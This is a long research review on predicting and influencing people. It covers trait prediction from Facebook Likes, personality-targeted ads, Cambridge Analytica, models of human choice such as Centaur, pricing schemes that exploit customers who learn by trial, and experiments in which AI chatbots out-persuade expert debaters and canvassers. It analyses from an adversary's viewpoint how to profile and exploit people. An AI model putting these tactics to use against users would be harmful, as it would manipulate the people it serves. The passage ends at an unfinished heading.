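### What Facebook Likes reveal

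Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook Likes, the pages and products they had endorsed with a click. The researchers condensed 55,814 different Likes into 100 numbers per person, which captured the main patterns in who liked what, and used these numbers to predict the volunteers' traits.

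Given one gay man and one straight man, the model could identify which was which 88% of the time. On the same test, it scored 95% for distinguishing black from white Americans, 85% for Democrats from Republicans, and 60% for people whose parents had separated from those whose parents had not. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay pages, so the model relied mostly on popular ones such as Britney Spears. Liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence.

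It is easier to tell which of two people belongs to a group than to label one person on their own. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample were gay, according to their profiles. A model with a score of 88% would typically label about 80% of each group correctly. Among 1,000 men, it would flag as gay 34 of the 43 who were gay and about 190 who were straight, so roughly 85% of those flagged would be straight.

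Personality scores predicted from Likes correlated with measured scores at 0.43 for openness to new experience and 0.40 for extraversion. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. But when people took the openness test twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.50, so Likes were almost as informative as the test. For the other traits, Likes did about half as well as a second test. Each additional Like improved the predictions less than the one before. A later meta-analysis cited in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* found average correlations of 0.29 to 0.40 between personality and people's traces on social media.

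### Advertisements matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested whether advertisers could profit from such predictions. Facebook let advertisers choose an audience by the pages people liked but not by personality, so the researchers used likes to stand in for personality. For example, they treated people who liked "Stargate" as introverts and people who liked "Making People Laugh" as extraverts. In the first two studies, each audience saw both ads designed for its personality and ads designed for the opposite one. In the third, an audience of mostly introverted gamers saw either a game's usual ad or a calmer one. The table gives sales or app installs per 100,000 people reached, calculated from the researchers' counts.

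| Product | People reached | Matched ad | Other ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 3,129,993 | 15 | 10 |
| Crossword app | 84,176 | 661 | 507 |
| Puzzle game | 534,250 | 374 | 324 |

Matching ads to personality raised beauty sales by 54%, but this was only one extra sale for about every 19,000 people. It was still worthwhile for the retailer, because the advertising cost per sale fell from about £12.70 to £8.10. For the crossword app, matching increased installs only among people low in openness. People high in openness installed it slightly more often after seeing the mismatched ad, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

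In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook, not the researchers, had decided which members of each audience saw each ad. Platforms try to show an ad to the people most likely to respond to it. Suppose an audience contains keen shoppers, who buy at a rate of 30 per 100,000, and others, who buy at a rate of 5. If keen shoppers make up half the people who see one ad and a fifth of those who see another, the first ad will produce 75% more purchases per viewer even if the two are equally persuasive.

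Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. They had originally controlled for age, and for gender in the crossword study, but those controls can't remove differences that only Facebook can observe. The crossword ads also reached uneven numbers of people. In the low-openness audience, 18,210 people saw the matching ad and 8,926 saw the mismatched ad. Bidding or budgets could have caused this gap, but so could the selection that the critics described.

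*New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024) warns that platforms' own tests still mix the effect of an ad with the effect of choosing who sees it. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, a 2026 study of news videos, also found signs that Meta had not distributed its ads at random.

The retailer gains whether Facebook found women who already wanted the product or the ads persuaded women who didn't, but the difference matters to the shopper. Even if the ads did persuade some women, the experiments don't show that those women regretted their purchases.

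### Cambridge Analytica

In 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had used a personality quiz to obtain the data of millions of Facebook users. Facebook put the number at up to 87 million. The firm had worked for Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump in the 2016 American election, and its managers had boasted of targeting voters by personality.

Nobody has measured how many votes Cambridge Analytica changed, because there was no comparable group of voters it hadn't targeted. Matz and colleagues mention news reports that one of the 2016 campaigns used psychological profiles to keep people from voting, but say it is uncertain whether the reports are true. Britain's Information Commissioner examined the firm's records and reported in 2020 that it had mostly used standard methods and that some of its staff doubted the methods' accuracy.

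Indirect evidence also suggests that Cambridge Analytica's effect was small. Targeted ads often reach the wrong people. In tests of 20 Facebook ads between 2016 and 2018, only 24% of the people reached by an ad aimed at African Americans said they belonged to that group. When researchers removed political ads from thousands of people's feeds before the 2020 election, they found no detectable effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. A campaign in 2016 might still have changed a few votes in a close state, but there is no good evidence that Cambridge Analytica did.

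### Learning how people choose

Knowing that someone is introverted gives only a rough idea of which of two offers she will take. Psychologists have more direct models of choice, and Ho and Griffiths (2021) describe how machine learning improved them in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*. In a 2015 competition to predict how many people would choose each of two gambles, entrants had only 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, and models by psychologists and economists generally beat standard machine learning. In a later competition with 210 pairs, machine learning won.

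Joshua Peterson and colleagues then collected choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles and published the results in 2021. Many older theories give each gamble a value

*V* = Σ π(*p*) × *u*(*x*),

where *u*(*x*) is how much a person cares about winning or losing *x*, and π(*p*) is how much weight she gives to its probability *p*. The higher a gamble's value, the more often people choose it. Theorists used to write the functions *u* and π by hand. Peterson and colleagues let a neural network find the versions that best fitted the data, and compared them with a network that was free to use any pattern at all.

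When trained on all the data, the unrestricted network beat every existing theory. A model that combined several classic theories did equally well with much less data. These models predict what share of a group will choose each gamble, which is enough for a seller who shows everyone the same offer, but they don't identify which customers will take it.

### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur, a single model intended to predict many kinds of decision. They took Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people had made over 10 million choices. For each choice, Centaur takes the instructions and everything that has happened to the participant so far as input, and gives a probability for each possible response.

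The researchers tested Centaur on people whose records they had left out of its training. They scored it by the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what the person actually did. Centaur scored 0.44, equivalent to giving the person's actual response a probability of 64% every time. Specialised psychological models scored 0.56, equivalent to 57%. Centaur also did better than a specialised model when the researchers changed an experiment's story from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they added a third option to a task that usually has two.

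Critics have raised several objections:

- **Poor imitation.** Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, let Centaur play on its own, so that it saw its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In one task the better of two options became the worse one halfway through. People switch after a few rounds, but Centaur switched only weakly and in some runs never did.
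- **Shortcuts.** Other researchers suspected that it mostly continued patterns in a person's past choices and ignored the task.
- **No theory of the mind.** *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur doesn't take part in experiments at all, and only reads a story about somebody who does and guesses how it continues.

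An adversary doesn't need a theory of the mind if its predictions are good, but poor imitation of people could be a serious handicap. A model that only repeats a person's last choice will usually be right about someone who seldom switches, but it will never predict a switch. An adversary who watches a customer in real time can correct such mistakes after each choice. One that has to practise on a simulated customer first, as Dezfouli and colleagues' program did, could learn tactics that fail on real people. The evidence on how well Centaur simulates people is mixed. Binz and colleagues found that it explored new options about as much as people do in one task, but Namazova and colleagues found that it did not behave like people in that same task. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) adds some support for the simulations, concluding that theories AI agents build from Centaur's simulated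 choices can also apply to real people.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on the same data and tested whether eight of them relied on shortcuts. When they hid what participants had seen and the results participants had received, but kept participants' past choices, predictions fell below chance, so the models were using the content of the task. They also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match one with 70 billion on familiar experiments, so this kind of prediction doesn't need an especially powerful machine.

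Behaviour in unfamiliar experiments was much harder to predict. Only three of the 14 models beat the best language model that had no training on human choices. An adversary who designs a new kind of offer therefore can't count on a model just because it predicts responses to old ones well. Each participant in the data took part in only one experiment, so the models couldn't learn how a person's behaviour in one task carries over to another.

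### Simulating named people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to predict individuals' responses across many topics. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys and played games for money, and two weeks later they answered the same questions again. The researchers then gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) what a participant had told them and asked it to answer other questions as that person.

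| Method | Correct answers to survey questions |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Basic facts about a person predicted her answers hardly better than assuming that she agreed with most people. The interview and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the consistency of the person's own answers.

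In the money games, however, the extra information did not help. The average error was 0.27 with basic facts and 0.29 with all the information, compared with 0.21 when people repeated the games. The simulated players also behaved more like textbook profit-maximisers than the real ones did. An adversary who wants someone's money would care more about these choices than about that person's views on religion or the family.

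A second set of simulations covers the biases themselves. It uses Twin-2K-500, a collection of over 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. According to *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), the participants completed a pricing study and 16 classic tasks on heuristics and biases, and later repeated them all. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) report that the original simulations matched participants' answers 71.7% of the time, about 88% as often as participants gave the same answer both times.

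Wang, Hunt and their colleagues reconstructed 12 experiments from these data and found that simulations could reproduce an average effect while revealing little about which people differed from it. They point out that shuffling the simulated answers among the participants would leave the average unchanged, even though the answers would no longer carry any information about the individuals they were assigned to. Newer models and richer information did not reliably solve the problem. A simulation might therefore help an adversary find a trap that works on the average customer without revealing which customers will fall for it.

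### Noise that no model removes

Predictions of what will happen to people over several years are far less accurate. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict how children and their families would be doing when the child was 15. They had nearly 13,000 pieces of information on each of more than 4,000 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The best predictions explained only about 20% of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and about 5% for outcomes such as eviction. A prediction that explains 20% of the variation has a typical error only about 11% smaller than that from guessing the average for everyone. A simple model with four predictors did almost as well as the best entries.

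Gigerenzer and Brighton divide prediction error into bias, variance and noise. Better methods and more examples can reduce bias and variance, but not noise. For example, no method could predict from a nine-year-old's records that her mother will lose her job four years later.

The amount of noise depends on what the predictor can observe. Suppose a woman orders coffee on 70% of mornings and tea on the rest. A café that knows only this does best by predicting coffee every day, which is right 70% of the time. If she orders tea whenever she has slept well, a company with access to her sleep tracker could be right every time. If she chooses on a whim, the tracker doesn't help. So new data can turn some noise into reducible error, but nobody knows in advance how much.

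Retest consistency is a useful measure of the noise in people's answers, but it doesn't limit how accurately a model can predict them. Suppose a man answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time, depending on his mood. His answers on two occasions agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, while a model that always predicts "yes" is right 80% of the time. Simulations could therefore exceed the 79.5% retest consistency in Park and colleagues' study even if people's answers stayed just as noisy.

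### Why good prediction may give little influence

Suppose an online shop has 1,000 visitors, of whom 500 will buy a lamp with or without seeing an ad, 480 won't buy one either way, and 20 will buy one only if they see an ad. A model that sorts the first two groups perfectly and gets all of the last 20 wrong is 98% accurate, but it doesn't help the shop make any extra sales. To influence people, the shop needs to predict the difference an ad makes to each person. Ordinary records don't contain that difference, because each visitor either saw the ad or didn't. The shop can estimate it only by comparing groups who saw the ad with groups who didn't, preferably in a randomised experiment.

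Tailoring also requires that different people respond best to different messages. Suppose message A raises support for a policy by 6 percentage points among young people and 2 among old people, while message B raises it by 2 among young people and 6 among old people. If the two groups are the same size, sending everyone the same message raises support by an average of 4 points, and sending each group its better message raises it by 6. If the sender guesses people's ages correctly only 70% of the time, the gain is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2, or 4.8 points. The errors reduce the benefit of tailoring from 2 points to 0.8.

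Now suppose that message A gains 6 points among the young and 4 among the old, and message B gains 3 and 2. The groups still differ, but A is best for both, so even perfect knowledge of everyone's age adds nothing to the gain. In general, tailoring adds

average of [max over *m* of *E*(*m*, *x*)] − max over *m* of [average of *E*(*m*, *x*)],

where *E*(*m*, *x*) is the effect of message *m* on person *x*. This is zero whenever one message works best for everybody.

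### Tailored and untailored AI messages

Language models can write a different message for every reader at almost no cost, so researchers can compare tailored and untailored messages directly. In a 2024 study of 8,587 people, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had OpenAI's GPT-4 write political messages with or without information about the reader's background and politics. The messages changed people's opinions, but the tailored ones were not significantly more persuasive overall.

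In a 2025 study, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without them, it did about as well as people. Human debaters gained no measurable benefit from the same facts. These results suggest that GPT-4 used the information well, but the study measured the effect of tailoring only indirectly, by comparing GPT-4 with human opponents both with and without the facts, and a study of this size leaves a wide margin of error.

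Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran three much larger experiments, with over 76,000 participants, 19 models and more than 700 political issues. Personalising the conversation increased its effect by less than one percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade and telling it which strategy to use each increased the effect much more. We should expect this if the best strategy is roughly the same for everyone, as with message A in the second example.

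Tailoring can give ads a small but real advantage that is hard to remove. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* examined political ads chosen to suit viewers' openness to experience. In a pilot study with 565 people, a pop-up warning that an ad might be targeted did not significantly reduce its persuasiveness, and the tailored ads also kept their advantage in the main studies.

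The comparisons may understate how much a chatbot gains from knowing its listener. In an "untailored" conversation it starts without personal facts, but it can still read and respond to each objection. A person who writes that she opposes a tax because her brother runs a small shop has told the chatbot something more useful than her age. The experiments, which are mostly about politics, measure the value of personal facts supplied beforehand, but they don't test what a company could do with years of records of how one customer responded to different offers.

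## How much a planner can take from someone who learns by trial, from 2017

Over years of dealing with the same company, the customer also learns which offers have served her well and can favour those. Since 2017, computer scientists have worked out how far this kind of learning protects her from a *planner*, an adversary that knows how she learns and chooses a whole sequence of offers with that in mind.

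### Learning with little regret

In this research, *regret* is how much better a learner would have done by sticking to the best single action in hindsight. It equals

max over *a* of [Σ *u*ₜ(*a*)] − Σ *u*ₜ(*a*ₜ),

where *a*ₜ is the action she chose in round *t* and *u*ₜ(*a*) is what action *a* would have paid in that round. Suppose a commuter spends 3,100 minutes travelling over 100 days. If cycling every day would have taken 3,000 minutes, and every other single choice longer, her regret is 100 minutes, or one minute a day.

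A *no-regret* method brings average regret per round towards zero over time, whatever payoffs an opponent chooses. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) describes a common one called exponential weights. In one version, an action's weight doubles whenever it would have paid off, and the learner picks actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. If Left would have paid off in five rounds and Right in three, their weights are 32 and 8, so she picks Left 80% of the time. As in matching pennies, she has to randomise to protect herself.

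Exponential weights is also *mean-based*, meaning it almost never picks an action whose average payoff so far is clearly below the best. Most standard no-regret methods have this property. A planner can exploit it by making an action pay well early on, then profiting later while the learner keeps choosing that action for its good average.

### Free at first, expensive later

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how a seller can exploit a buyer who learns by trial. In a small version of the paper's example, four customers visit a shop every day for 120 days. Two of them value the day's item at $1, one at $2 and one at $4, and the seller can't tell them apart. The items cost him nothing. He would earn $4 a day, or $480 in all, whether he fixed the price at $1, $2 or $4.

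Instead, he gives the items away for 60 days and then charges $4. Each customer tracks her total gain from buying and keeps buying until it falls to zero, which is what she would have gained by never buying.

| Value of an item to the customer | Stops buying after | Her final gain | She pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 (two customers) | Day 80 | $0 each | $80 each |
| $2 | Day 120 | $0 | $240 |
| $4 | Day 120 | $240 | $240 |

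The $2 customer gains $120 while the items are free. She then loses $2 a day, so her total falls to zero on the last day. The seller takes in $640, a third more than at the best fixed price. Yet no customer has regret, because none would have done better by always buying or never buying. Three of them would have done better to stop on day 60, but regret compares their choices only with a single action repeated every day.

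The items would have been worth $960 if every customer had bought every day. Braverman and colleagues prove that over a long enough run the seller can take as close to all of that value as he likes. He offers several options, each free at first and overpriced later, and staggers the changes so that customers keep buying. He can set every price before the first day, and the same schedule works whatever the customers' values are. He has to know that customers learn in a mean-based way, but he needs no data about individuals.

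Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, extended the result to auctions with any number of mean-based bidders. They call their auction "fairly impractical" because it alternates between ordinary bidding and huge surcharges.

The seller's extra income doesn't necessarily leave customers worse off. At a fixed price of $2, each customer would have gained exactly the amount in the table, and the seller earns more only because the $1 customers now buy too. At a fixed price of $1, however, the customers would have been $240 better off in total. Under the full scheme, they keep almost nothing.

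A customer can defeat the free-then-expensive schedule by refusing to pay more than an item is worth to her. The seller can then charge $2 from the start and add a $1 option on day 41. The $4 customer gains $2 a day at the old price and would gain $3 at the new one. But the new option's total gain catches up only on day 120, when 3 × 80 equals 2 × 120, so she pays $2 throughout, like a phone customer who stays on an old plan because it has served her well. The seller takes in $560. For some distributions of values, falling prices of this kind can earn arbitrarily many times as much as the best fixed price.

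Braverman and colleagues also found a no-regret method that limits the seller to roughly what the best fixed price would earn. A customer who uses it compares her results with what she would have got by buying as if she valued the item less. In the first schedule, the $2 customer would see that buying like a $1 customer, who stops after day 80, would have left her with $80 instead of nothing.

### Swap regret

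The *Stackelberg value* is the most a planner can earn by committing to a strategy in advance when the other side plays its best response. For the seller, it is the income from the best fixed price. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that under mild conditions a planner can earn almost this much per round from any no-regret learner. The planner repeats the same strategy until the learner settles on her best response to it.

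The planner can't beat the Stackelberg value by a lasting margin if one side's gain is the other's loss, as in matching pennies, or if the learner has no *swap regret*. Swap regret is how much better she would have done by replacing one action with another every time she took it, where each action can have a different replacement. The commuter might find that no single form of transport would have beaten her mixture, but that the train would have been quicker on the days she took the bus. She would then have swap regret but no ordinary regret.

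If she has no swap regret, each action she chose was close to the best response to the planner's average behaviour in the rounds where she chose it. This protects her because the planner could have committed to that average from the start, so he earned no more than the Stackelberg value across those rounds.

Any no-regret method gives this protection to a learner with only two actions, A and B. Replacing every A with B means always playing B, and the reverse replacement means always playing A. Her gain from exchanging the two actions is the sum of the gains from those changes, so if neither change would have helped, the exchange wouldn't have helped either.

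The shop's customers had only two actions in the first schedule, and the seller still earned more than he would have at the best fixed price. The theorem doesn't cover his case because he didn't know what the items were worth to each customer. If he had known that one customer valued them at $2, he could have charged her $2 a day and earned $240, exactly what he earned from her under the schedule. His extra profit came from charging customers different amounts without having to identify them.

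### A game with three actions

With three actions, a no-regret learner can lose to a planner who knows all her payoffs. Hartline works through a game from Deng and colleagues' paper. Each cell below gives the planner's payoff, then the learner's, with 0.1 standing in for a small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

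The Stackelberg value is zero. If the planner commits to Up less than half the time, the learner plays Middle and the planner loses 2 a round. If he plays Up between 50% and about 91% of the time, she plays Right and he earns at most zero. If he plays Up more often than that, she plays Left and he earns zero.

Suppose he instead plays Up for 100 rounds and then Down for 100. She always plays the action with the highest total so far.

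| Rounds completed | Left's total | Middle's total | Right's total | She plays next | Planner's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | −100 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | −90 | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 200 | −90 | 0 | 0 | – | 180 |

The planner makes 180, almost 1 per round. The learner ends with zero, and since no single action would have earned more, she has no regret. But if she had played Middle instead every time she played Right, she would have earned 90. She didn't switch because Middle's total still included 100 losses from the first half.

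A learner who avoids swap regret keeps a separate record for each action, covering only the rounds in which she plays it. When she moves to Right, she starts a new record, in which every round that the planner plays Down adds 1 to Middle and nothing to Right. She soon moves to Middle, and the planner loses 2 a round.

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that low swap regret is also necessary. If a learning method can end up with swap regret *R*, there is a game in which a planner earns at least *R*/2 more than the Stackelberg value over the same rounds. The proof tailors the game to the method, giving the planner eight actions if the learner has three, so a method with high swap regret may still be safe in a particular market. A learner with private information, like the shop's customers, needs a stronger safeguard, because a planner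 can exploit her even if she has low swap regret for each value she might place on the item.

### What protection costs

Low swap regret takes a long time to achieve. Suppose a learner has ten options with payoffs between 0 and 1 and can see afterwards the payoff each would have given. Hartline's formulas guarantee an average regret below 0.1 after about 920 rounds, but an average swap regret that low only after about 9,200. If she sees only the result of the option she picked, the guarantee for even ordinary regret takes about 16,000 rounds. These guarantees cover the worst case, and she may learn much faster in practice. Still, someone who chooses a phone contract every two years won't make 920 such choices in her life. *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (2025) notes that newer methods work better with many options, but the number of rounds they need grows exponentially as the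 permitted swap regret shrinks.

The safer no-swap-regret method can also earn less. *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (2026) found that in simulated auctions, pricing games and simple matrix games, switching to it from a no-regret method usually lowered a player's payoff and raised her opponent's. The paper examines whether slower learning explains this. However, the opponents in these simulations were other learning programs, and the method's protection is meant for games against planners.

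A planner can still exploit a learner who gives more weight to recent experience. In *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026) describe a game with three actions on each side and a learner who has low regret over every stretch of rounds. The planner earns about 1/2 per round from her, more than the Stackelberg value of 1/3.

Fikioris and colleagues also study learners on a budget, who must decide whether to spend now or save for later. No method can guarantee such a learner low regret against every sequence of offers, because she may run out of money before the best ones arrive. But they found an efficient method that keeps her within her budget and gives the planner no lasting advantage beyond a version of the Stackelberg value that accounts for the budget.

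Even a well-protected learner loses a little while she is learning. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) examines games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and a planner knows the learner's method. If she adjusts at the best speed, his extra winnings grow with the square root of the number of rounds. In a game 100 times as long, he wins ten times as much extra, so his extra winnings per round fall by 90%.

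The planner may also not know the payoffs. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes that a computer can efficiently compute the Stackelberg value from a full table of payoffs, but a real seller seldom has that table. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, prove that in some games the planner needs exponentially many rounds to discover his best fixed strategy against a mean-based learner, but could find it fairly quickly against a learner with no swap regret. The mean-based learner reacts so slowly that her behaviour reveals little about what she wants.

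The learner can also mislead the planner on purpose. A proof in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes a learner who acts as though her payoffs were different and punishes the planner for using his best strategy. He eventually abandons that strategy, even though he began with correct advice, and she still ends up with little regret.

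### Two learners who are each protected

All these guarantees concern a single learner. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) proves that a planner can manipulate two learners together even if neither has swap regret. In the paper's example, the planner and both learners each choose 0 or 1 in every round. Each learner wants to match the planner, and the planner wants the learners to differ from each other.

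Both learners use the same method and see the same history, so they always have the same probability *p* of choosing 1. Because they choose independently, they differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is highest, at 50%, when *p* is one half. If the planner tosses a fair coin every round, chance sometimes produces more 1s than 0s. Both learners then lean towards 1 and differ less often. At *p* = 0.6, they differ 48% of the time. If the planner alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 instead, the history stays balanced and the learners differ almost exactly half the time.

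The proof guarantees the planner an advantage of only about six millionths of a unit per round over the best fixed strategy. The real advantage is about 1.5 extra disagreements per 100 rounds, according to a rough calculation from the same formulas. The learners lose nothing, since each matches the planner about half the time either way. The example proves that protecting each person separately may not protect a group, but it doesn't show that the group suffers much. In other games, the planner's gain could harm the learners.

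Collina and colleagues also show that learners can protect themselves if they all follow an agreed procedure. In every round, the procedure calculates a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player would gain by changing alone. Calculating one is very slow in large games, and the researchers prove that no efficient procedure can work in every game unless a standard assumption in computing theory is wrong. If the learners shared secret random numbers, they could act as a single player. But the researchers point out that competing sellers in an online marketplace may not trust each other enough to do this, and that regulators often restrict what competitors may share. A shop's customers would find sharing secret numbers even harder, since most of them never meet.

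### Whether people learn this way

The customer who values the item at $2 pays $4 a day for 60 days. Braverman and colleagues argue that she looks foolish only because the reader knows the high price will last, while for all she knows it is temporary. But a shopper who can see the price doesn't need experience to turn down a $4 item she values at $2, and few people would buy it. The model suits choices whose costs or benefits become clear only afterwards, such as how much an advertiser should bid for a place next to search results.

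The best-known evidence comes from such advertisers. In 2015 Nekipelov and colleagues found that most bidders they studied on Microsoft's search engine Bing behaved as if they had little regret. They didn't know what a click was worth to each advertiser, so they looked for a value that would make the advertiser's bids reasonable. As Cai and colleagues point out, they made no claim about how the bidders learned. Both mean-based methods and methods that resist a planner can produce low regret, and some advertisers leave their bidding to software. Hartline also cites a 2017 study by Nisan and Noti, in which a model based on low regret predicted people's behaviour in experiments better than classical models did.

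People may forget too quickly for the free-then-expensive schedule to work. Suppose the $2 customer learns like the Q-learners from the button experiments, moving her estimate a quarter of the way towards each new result. After the free period, she expects to gain $2 from buying. Three purchases at $4 lower her estimate to $1, then to 25 cents, then to −31 cents, and she stops. She has overpaid three times instead of 60. But she may be easier to win back with another free offer, and a planner who knew how fast she forgot could shorten the cycle. The programs that steered people between two buttons also began with frequent rewards and then made them rarer.

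An experiment could separate these possibilities by varying the length of the free period. A mean-based $2 customer would make one overpriced purchase for every free item she had received, while the forgetful one would make about three after any long free period. Researchers could also have people play the three-action game against the planner's two-phase strategy and count how many rounds they take to move from Right to Middle. The researchers would have to show players what every action would have paid, because someone who sees only her own results could fail to switch to Middle just because she lacks that information.

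## AI systems that persuade and manipulate in conversation, from 2023

The learners in these models change their behaviour only when they see results, but people also change their minds because of what others tell them. Since 2023, researchers have tested how well language models can persuade people. A chatbot can answer each objection as it comes up, and one company can run thousands of such conversations at once.

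### Two ways to change a mind

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives the listener facts and reasons she can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses her judgement, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) uses "persuasion" for both.

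A salesman who shows a customer a kettle's three-year guarantee is persuading her. If he invents the guarantee, he is manipulating her, but she may buy the kettle either way. A researcher who records only whether she bought it can't tell which he did. Most experiments on AI measure changes in opinion or behaviour, so they count both persuasion and manipulation.

Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that is in her interest and show her the evidence. An AI that was extremely good at finding deals that benefit both sides could persuade a great many people without manipulating any of them. A perfectly rational listener would accept the same deals, so accepting them doesn't mean a person is exploitable.

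### From messages to conversations

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared language models with human persuaders. On average, the two were about equally persuasive. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, which could easily be due to chance, and results varied widely between studies.

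That average comes mostly from older systems. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In seven of the 12, people read a single message and could not reply.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports AISI's three experiments on political issues. Talking with a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

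In another 2025 study, Hause Lin and colleagues had AI systems argue for a leading candidate before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, the conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, and the AI persuaded mainly with relevant facts and evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, says the effects were several times as large as those of typical political ads.

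### Against champion debaters and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could beat people who are good at persuading, a question the earlier work had left open. It reported four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether their partner was an AI or a person.

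The table shows how much each group of people raised agreement, compared with a chat about a non-political subject, and how much more the AI raised it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Rise in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
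| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

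For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts. They were slightly more persuasive than before, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The AI's lead over the debaters, calculated separately for each experiment, was 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it.

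In the first two experiments, even the best individual human persuader was an estimated 4.0 points below the AI. The researchers made 318 such estimates, counting the coached debaters twice. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people.

In the fourth experiment, which involved real money, eighteen canvassers and an AI, Claude Opus 4.6, each tried to get participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a chat on another subject, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by 21p. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that giving away part of a pound may be weak evidence about larger donations. A donor may also be glad to have given, so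 the extra 14p does not measure exploitation.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the first three experiments. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave. One conversation therefore changes most people's views only for a while, but a persuader can still benefit by collecting the money or the vote straight away.

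### Volume of information or a model of the listener

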